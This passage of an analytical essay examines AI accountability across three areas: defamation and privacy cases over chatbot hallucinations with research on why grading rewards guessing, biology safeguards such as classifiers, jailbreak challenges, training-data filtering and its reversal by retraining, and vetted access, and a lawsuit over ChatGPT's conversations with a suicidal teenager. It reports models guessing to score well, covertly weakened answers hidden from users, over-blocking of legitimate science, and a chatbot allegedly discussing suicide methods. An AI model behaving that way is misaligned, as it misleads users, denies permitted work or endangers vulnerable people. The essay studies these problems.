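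Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025), and Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the summary (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025). She also found that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages. Either finding would have decided the case without the warning.

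The warning worked because defamation depends on what the reader believes. Walters never saw the warning and could not have protected himself by checking anything. A case would be harder if the reader ignored the warning, believed the accusation and repeated it.

OpenAI's engineering work to reduce hallucination also helped its legal defence. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that a company which takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that American public figures must prove in defamation cases. On this reading, a company gets the same protection whether or not those steps succeed.

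*Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google liable in June 2026 for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results, because the summaries are the company's own words. The court did so even though the summaries carry a notice that AI answers may include mistakes. If a summary is Google's own statement, the notice seems a weak defense, much as a newspaper could not easily excuse a false headline by warning that its headlines may be untrue. Google is contesting the ruling, according to *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (MediaPost, 2026).

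In July, Google also failed to end an American defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. The ruling only lets the case continue, so American law on such claims still rests largely on a trial court's decision in Georgia.

European privacy law offers another route, which doesn't depend on whether readers believe the false claim. The EU's data protection regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase it if it is wrong. In April 2024 the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT had given a public figure the wrong date of birth. OpenAI had replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb complained to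 Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen he had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed the story with true details such as his home town. Noyb asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and make it adjust the model. It argues that a disclaimer is no defence, because the law has no exception for false data that comes with a warning.

A strong point in favour of noyb's view is that it places the duty on the only party that can change the model. But the law assumes that an organisation keeps records it can correct. A language model has billions of learned numbers that together make some dates more likely than others, with no entry for anybody's birthday.

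### Why training produces falsehoods

In September 2025, Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, showed mathematically that pre-training would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their main example was birthdays. They revised the argument for the journal *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

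Their central idea is that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose somebody mixes true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones and asks which are which. A language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We count a statement as "true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability, namely one divided by the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then says:

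*share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share misjudged in the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration error*

The factor of two arises because true and false statements each make up half the test. If a model misjudges 10% of the statements, for example, the share of its output that is false will be at least 20% minus the two corrections.

The first correction is tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The second correction should also be small, because pre-training pushes models towards good calibration. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen, as when it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance.

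The theorem predicts which errors to expect. A model can learn to recognise misspellings even of words it has rarely seen, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never read somebody's birthday can only guess. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the proportion of such gaps. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings and 200 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a simpler version of the theorem, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

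Other errors come from a poor match between the model and the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text as parts of words instead of single letters. A related model that spells words out before answering gave the correct count.

The theory is weakest on invented references, the mistakes that got lawyers into trouble. Books and articles usually appear in many places, so the argument about birthdays predicts few invented references, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same is presumably true of well-known court decisions. This explanation is plausible but much less precise than the theorem.

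*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that the 2023 framework has no independent notion of truth, because it defines a fact as a statement that could appear in the kind of documents the model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that Wikipedia doesn't, even if it is true. The newer theorem is less affected by this problem because it starts from any division of statements into valid and false. However, it doesn't explain how to make that division, which is often the difficult part outside cases such as birthdays and spelling.

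None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is useless and badly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucination is not inevitable. The theorem covers pre-trained models before post-training, which could teach them to abstain when unsure.

### Why grading rewards guessing

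Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but can't lower it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only a little. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they end up with models that guess.

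The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess would average 0.6 points.

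| How sure the model is | Ordinary grading | Threshold 50% (wrong answer costs 1) | Threshold 75% (costs 3) | Threshold 90% (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can adapt to it. They also want the major benchmarks to adopt this rule. Another specialist hallucination test would change little if every other test still rewarded guessing.

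To show how accuracy scores discourage caution, they gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions. They also added a simple check: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Right with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
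|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. Most users would probably welcome that, but all four models would drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Once the questions stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the check.

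The researchers also report that the check won when the stated penalty was zero. For that comparison, they had it pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that caution helps under every rule.

More seriously, the models did not adapt well enough. They abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but with penalties of three or nine points, all four still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. Stating the penalty exposes overconfidence, but developers still have to remove it through training.

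### Have benchmark makers changed their scoring?

The technical remedy thus depends on a social one, because a developer that trains its model to abstain will fall in the rankings unless the people who run the rankings change the rules. Some have changed them. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, released a benchmark of difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty for wrong guesses as the benchmark's distinguishing feature. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company then put the benchmark into its main index in place of tests that included MMLU-Pro, one of the nine that gave no credit for uncertainty. The company's version of a legal benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest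 is.

This is only part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. AA-Omniscience is still a separate test of hallucination, although its place in a prominent index gives developers a reason to care about it. Many of Artificial Analysis's other benchmarks still count right answers or completed tasks, so a coding agent that admits it can't solve a problem scores no better than one that submits a broken solution.

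The penalty already changes who wins. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results as of early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The published figures are enough to work out the rest of this table, with small rounding errors:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
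|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or answered in part | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 69% | 11% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Artificial Analysis calls the fourth row the hallucination rate. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest, at 4%. A low rate alone doesn't make a model good, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

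Models still improved a lot over the year. In November 2025 even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The best score is now 54, even though the company has made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from the new scoring. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates had fallen considerably before anyone changed a major benchmark, and nobody has run an experiment in which only the incentives changed. Developers can also reduce hallucination without waiting for benchmarks to change. In 2025, GPT-5-mini already abstained on many questions. It answered slightly fewer questions correctly than OpenAI's older o4-mini, which answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the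 time. The incentive that OpenAI's researchers describe is real, but it is a little convenient for OpenAI that they blame tests the whole field uses.

User preferences can also encourage guessing, because some users will prefer a chatbot that always has an answer to one that declines or hedges on more than a third of hard questions. Users also rarely say how sure they want the model to be, which Kalai and colleagues list as a drawback of putting a confidence threshold in the question. Someone planning a pub quiz and someone checking the load limit of a lift may use the same words, so the model has to infer how much a mistake would matter.

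### The four questions

Incentives explain better than evidence why companies made users responsible for checking answers. A warning let companies sell a product with a known fault, and no study had shown that readers could catch the errors. Courts had a better reason to hold lawyers responsible, since lawyers are paid to know whether a case exists. Companies returned to training fixes because of new evidence about why models guess, although the lawsuits and privacy complaints gave them a further motive.

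Lawyers could meet their new duty to check AI output, though checking took up some of the time that AI had saved them. Most people who represent themselves could not check nearly as well, and Walters and Holmen could do nothing about what a chatbot told somebody else. Developers could address hallucination throughout, as the models of late 2026 show.

Errors in tests fell sharply. Measured harm in the courts may also have fallen during 2026, but late entries could still erase the apparent decline. There is no count of the other people who believed a false answer.

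The institutions that gave users the duty to check also set up no way to find out whether checking worked. The main record of fake citations in court exists because one lecturer was curious. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts that American courts should have to report AI-related sanctions to their central administrative office. That would make the count official, but it would still miss fake cases that nobody noticed.

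## Biological knowledge with peaceful and harmful uses: from refusals to data filtering and vetted access

An answer about biology can do harm because it is true. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses two examples to explain why the company can't easily separate dangerous biology from useful biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

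Suppose a vaccine researcher and an attacker send a chatbot the same question. The correct answer is the same for both, and the model sees only their words. If it asks what the answer is for, the attacker can say "a vaccine". The harm depends on the person, which suggests a policy fix, but the help comes from the model, which suggests a technical one. People have therefore tried remedies all the way from the scientific journal to the laboratory:

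| Remedy | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in publishing | Few people have the knowledge, and all of them agree to keep it quiet | Knowledge that is already in print |
| Usage rules | The company notices misuse, and users fear losing their accounts | People who don't care about the rules |
| Trained refusals | The model can recognise a harmful request | Jailbreaks, and retraining by anyone who has the weights |
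| Classifiers | An attacker needs a lot of help, so the classifier has many chances to catch it | Short exchanges, and research that looks the same whoever does it |
| Removal of knowledge | The developer can find the dangerous text, and most users can do without it | Text that a user or a search tool puts in the prompt |
| Vetted access | Legitimate users can prove who they are | Insiders, stolen passwords, scientists without a well-known employer |
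| Screening of DNA orders | An attacker has to buy DNA from a seller that checks | Sellers that don't check, and sequences that the software doesn't recognise |

### From journals to refusals

In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government asked the journals Science and Nature to leave important details out of two papers on bird flu. The following March the board supported publishing revised versions, and both papers came out in full later that year. Even when scientists agree to withhold something, they can protect only new discoveries, but language models learn from decades of papers that are already public.

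AI developers show similar restraint. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) leaves out the attack scenarios the company takes most seriously, because describing them might encourage someone to try them.

Usage policies make users responsible for avoiding misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to users in every industry, and the company may warn, throttle, suspend or ban anyone it suspects of breaking the rules. This may deter a curious student who has an account to lose, but it will not deter someone prepared to commit mass murder.

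Refusals don't depend on the user's good behaviour, but for years they were easy to get around. When Anthropic first promised to protect its more dangerous models against persistent misuse, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

That promise is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the protections a model must have at each level of dangerous ability. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

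When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model met that threshold. It could not rule out that the model did, because Opus 4 performed clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Such tests take longer as models get closer to the threshold. Anthropic had also decided before the launch to apply the protections early, to give itself time to find and fix their faults. It said it might remove them if the model turned out not to need them.

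Acting early was reasonable because unnecessary protections would inconvenience some biologists only until Anthropic lifted them, whereas nobody could take back advice that had already helped an attacker.

ASL-3 has two parts. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Classifiers block harmful help, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not design the classifiers to block single, commonly available facts.

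That choice is based on the assumption that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only now and then would be of little use. Anthropic reached this conclusion after consulting biosecurity experts. In a public challenge with questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first question. Only four of them got answers to all eight questions, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each.

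Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Such limited availability is a serious obstacle for somebody who needs help throughout a two-month project, but somebody who could get a complete plan in an afternoon and carry it out alone might only have to wait a week. Anthropic thinks this second kind of attacker is less likely, but acknowledges that it cannot be confident of that.

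It also chose a fixed baseline, with safeguards meant to prevent harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. A fixed baseline is unlikely to hide a growing danger, unlike the moving one in the company's later jailbreak severity scale.

The classifiers also block legitimate work. In tests before the launch, they blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3% of the questions in a difficult virology exam, although the exam leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic therefore exempts some customers from particular classifiers. Its staff vet each customer by hand, checking that the organisation is genuine, keeps its systems secure and has followed the usage policy. They continue to monitor these customers and can turn the classifiers back on.

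### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Refusals and classifiers leave the biological knowledge inside the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep it out from the start.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch on different versions of the same text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small by commercial standards. The filter first searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others, about 8% of the main training text. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

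To measure the filter's effect safely, the researchers used public multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, but always choosing the longest one scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance while knowing very little. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the filtered models on a version that never shows the options together, and the models did no better than chance. The filter caused no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

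O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, in 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best alternatives the team tested. One of these alternatives was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

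Filtering doesn't help when the information is in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text.

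How much this gap matters depends on how easily an attacker can find the text. An attacker who can find it with a search engine could read it without a model, though a model may still help by explaining it. The gap could even be useful to a company that runs its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous knowledge and letting only trusted users connect the model to a library that contains that knowledge.

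A filter that removes whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave the rest of biology intact. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. On medical text, it performed like an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute, compared with only about 30 times less when whole documents were removed. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger.

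They also tested the common worry that a model trained on filtered data may not understand a danger well enough to refuse to help with it. Models trained on data filtered token by token learned to refuse medical questions better than the model trained on unfiltered data.

The choice of medicine also shows that filtering out a subject can make a model useless to people who need it for legitimate work, such as doctors or, in the case of virology, vaccine developers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a possible solution. The main network has a small extra module for each of four dual-use fields, and training steers what the model learns about a field into that field's module. A developer could then switch a module on for approved users and off for everyone else. The experiments centred on models with about 800 million parameters, so commercial use is some way off.

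The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering a very large dataset is expensive and that filters make mistakes. Outsiders can't easily tell how well developers handle these problems. By 2025, several leading companies had said they filtered their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they evaluated the results.

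### One model for two kinds of customer

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Its classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it blocked much more on Fable 5 because it had begun to worry about well-resourced attackers doing risky research, and because its models had become better at scientific work. In one test, the new model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapy. Without special training, it outperformed programs built specifically for work on proteins.

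Fable 5 therefore handed most questions about biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 at first lacked only the cyber safeguards and kept those for biology and chemistry. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give a small number of life scientists the model without them.

A classifier has to judge from the wording of a request whether it is dangerous. Under vetted access, the help someone gets depends on whether Anthropic approved the customer, so two people can send the same words and get different help. This suits dual-use biology, where the wording often reveals very little about whether a request is dangerous.

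But identity is only a rough guide to intentions. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could bring him to trial. If the FBI was right, he would have passed any reasonable check of his employer and qualifications. An outsider can also steal an approved customer's access key, so Anthropic pays other companies to look for leaked ones. In effect, customers also give up some privacy because vetting is imperfect. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

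Legitimate researchers bore most of the cost, as the changes since May 2025 show:

| Time | Most users | Professional biologists |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | A narrow block on help with biological weapons | Vetted organisations can get exemptions |
| June 2026, Fable 5 | Most biology and chemistry questions go to Opus 4.8 | The same, with an access programme to follow |
| August 2026, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology questions go to a weaker model | Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5 |
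| Later in 2026, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | As in August | The first participants in a new programme can use Mythos 5.1 |
| November 2026, Mythos 5.2 | Research in the life sciences still requires approval for the full model | Life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic knowingly chose the broad block. A more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, according to Anthropic, and most customers had no need for biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls the result "a flood of false positives".

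To reduce them, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts to comment on the changes. It then produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about their test results, and students can ask it about cells. Drug developers gained very little from the August update.

Even proof of identity did not help them at first. In August Anthropic offered a plan for academic scientists whose positions it had verified, but its *Expanding support for scientists* explains that researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus models. Verified physicists could use Fable 5 for research.

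The US government helped set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which now admits biologists. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, though the company was working with the government to admit foreign ones. An organisation's location is as poor a test of its intentions as nationality was in the June export order.

Ordinary models can also catch up with restricted ones quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of designing new proteins, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1, which scored 79.1%. Sending sensitive questions to an Opus model therefore protects people only while that model is clearly weaker or its own safeguards hold.

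### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 notified users when it passed a biology question to another model, but not when it deliberately gave weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card revealed this restriction. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

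AI researchers were furious, including some safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. On 10 June, a day after the launch, the company said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and reversed the policy, keeping the restriction but making it visible.

Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to get around. Somebody who sees a refusal knows to try different wording, and methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking depend on learning whether an attempt got through. The hidden limit did not cover biology, but the same practice in biology would be worse than a refusal. A scientist might mistake a deliberately weak answer for the model's best and drop a promising treatment. Users also could not report false alarms they never saw, so Anthropic would lose one of the main ways to find out how its safeguards harm legitimate users.

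### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can vet the users of a model once its weights are public. Downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by several months. Unless the developers of downloadable models remove dangerous knowledge, vetted access at a company such as Anthropic will delay the spread of that knowledge by about that long. The delay still helps if governments and laboratories use it to prepare.

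Filtering is therefore more important for open models than for closed ones. It is already common among specialised biology models, whose developers typically publish the weights. For example, developers left a large amount of data about viruses out of the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well filtering works. A protein language model learns patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worsened predictions about viral proteins and left other predictions almost unchanged. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters,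 the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

However, the protection was uneven, because a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss in performance. The researchers could also remove the protection by training a filtered model further on the missing proteins, which restored its performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was at most about $80, even for the largest model.

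Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. For language models, getting that text could be the real obstacle. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed for their experiments had cost more than $200,000 to create, and they were fairly harmless. Assembling dangerous material would take rare expertise. Protein models lack this protection because large public databases already hold protein sequences that a model can learn from.

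So filtering is a good safeguard against beginners who download a model and run it unmodified, but a much weaker one against people who have the right data and know how to train models.

### Screening DNA orders

Using biological knowledge to make people ill also requires physical materials, such as DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works no matter which AI model the customer used, so it remains useful after a developer releases an open model.

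AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in Science that protein-design programs could alter known toxins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. Before publishing, they worked with DNA companies on an update that caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function. Screening is therefore a policy fix that needs regular technical updates.

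At the start of 2026, no federal law required all American sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework directing researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that do. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline, leaving researchers unsure which rules applied. Britain's screening guidance, also from 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, and American senators introduced a bill with a similar aim soon afterwards. Both were still proposals in early 2026, so the law may have changed since.

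The case for compulsory screening is strong because a careful seller can't stop a customer from buying from a careless one. If every seller has to screen, careful sellers also stop losing business for doing so.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

Some experts think controls on information add little protection, because the main thing attackers lack is laboratory skill. Scientists learn much of this skill through practice and find it hard to put into words. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have hurt anyone. On this view, a chatbot that repeats textbook material poses no great danger, and blocking it mainly harms students and researchers.

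The disagreement is about uplift, the extra ability that a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools already provide. The research group Active Site tested this directly in the summer of 2025 by randomly assigning 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks from virus research with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance. The results are consistent with AI doing anything from slightly reducing the success rate to more than doubling it.

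This supports the sceptics' view of beginners using mid-2025 models. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it similarly conceded that the risk of AI helping individuals get such weapons was "not yet empirically established". But its experts also said the work requires a lot of both knowledge and skill and often fails. If so, better advice about why an experiment failed might help even people with little skill.

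Most of the evidence for uplift concerns later models and comes from the companies that make them. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could provide significant uplift to a malicious actor. The announcement did not include the supporting assessments. A company might exaggerate the danger to advertise its model's abilities, though Anthropic was also turning away paying customers because of that danger.

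Anthropic's work on medicines offers firmer evidence of what its models can do. The company asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. This shows that the model can produce working biological designs, but professionals did the laboratory work. After tests that included an exercise with expert biologists, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next risk level in its policy.

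Skill is therefore a bottleneck for some attackers but not others. The need for it is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot will turn a beginner into a bioterrorist, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger from a government programme or a trained scientist, who already has the skill and may lack a workable design. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Filtering and vetting are least likely to stop such attackers, because they can also afford to retrain an open model or set up a respectable-looking laboratory.

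The bottleneck may not last either. Shortly before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly. If machines can do more of the delicate work, an attacker will need less practice, and controls on equipment and materials will matter more.

### The four questions

Forecasts drove these changes more than incidents did. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 because it could not rule out a danger, and it widened the biology block after tests of a stronger model. Commercial incentives affected the details. Anthropic wanted to launch Fable 5 quickly, so it accepted a crude classifier that blocked biologists.

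Vetted access gave new responsibilities to the people who approve customers, including US officials, and required scientists to prove they were legitimate. Developers who keep their weights private can enforce decisions about who gets access. Developers of open models can act only before release. DNA sellers can act regardless of what developers did, though in early 2026 the law mostly let sellers choose whether to do so.

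Nobody can say whether *measured harm* fell, because biological attacks are so rare that even a large reduction in the risk might not show up for decades. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that real-world statistics could not support an estimate of the risk. The tests measure substitutes, such as answers to exam questions or hours spent on a jailbreak.

The drawbacks would be easier to measure, but the published figures cover only some of them. Anthropic reported how many fewer biology questions Fable 5 passed to a weaker model after the August update. It did not report how many harmful requests the looser classifier missed, how many scientists applied for access, or how long they waited.

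## Suicide and self-harm conversations: product defect or misuse by the user

In a conversation about suicide, the user is the person at risk, whereas with biology the main worry is that a user will hurt other people. Closing the account of a suicidal user therefore protects nobody. OpenAI nevertheless has a usage rule against asking ChatGPT for help with self-harm, and it relied on that rule in court in November 2025.

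Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In their *Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

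### The claim of a defective design

California law can hold a company liable for a defective product even if the company was careful. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o, the model their son used, is defective under both tests. They blame features that they say foster dependence, including its memory for personal details, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users.

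The plaintiffs' most specific allegation is that OpenAI detected the danger and did not intervene. They say its classifier flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but no system ended the conversations, told his parents or made sure he reached human help. OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material, so they argue it could have intervened here too.

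The classifier gave the other 354 messages lower confidence scores, and a system that automatically ends conversations at low confidence would also cut off bereaved people, novelists and nurses. But OpenAI already had staff who reviewed the conversations of users planning to hurt others, and it could have done something similar for a user with hundreds of flags.

In their *First Amended Complaint* (October 2025), the Raines also allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. They say ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says instead that the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions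 and respond with empathy. Both accounts could be true if the written rules differed from the training, and internal documents may settle the matter.

It is also unclear whether a flat refusal is safer, because someone who has told nobody else may take it as a rejection. The Raines cite an open letter in which clinicians recommend a middle course. ChatGPT would immediately say that it isn't human and can't give the support the user needs, then direct the user to someone they trust or to 988, the American crisis line.

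### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, attributing the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and include a warning not to rely on ChatGPT as the only source of facts. A similar warning helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim, but that case depended on whether a reader believed a false statement, and the Raines' claim doesn't require ChatGPT to have said anything false.

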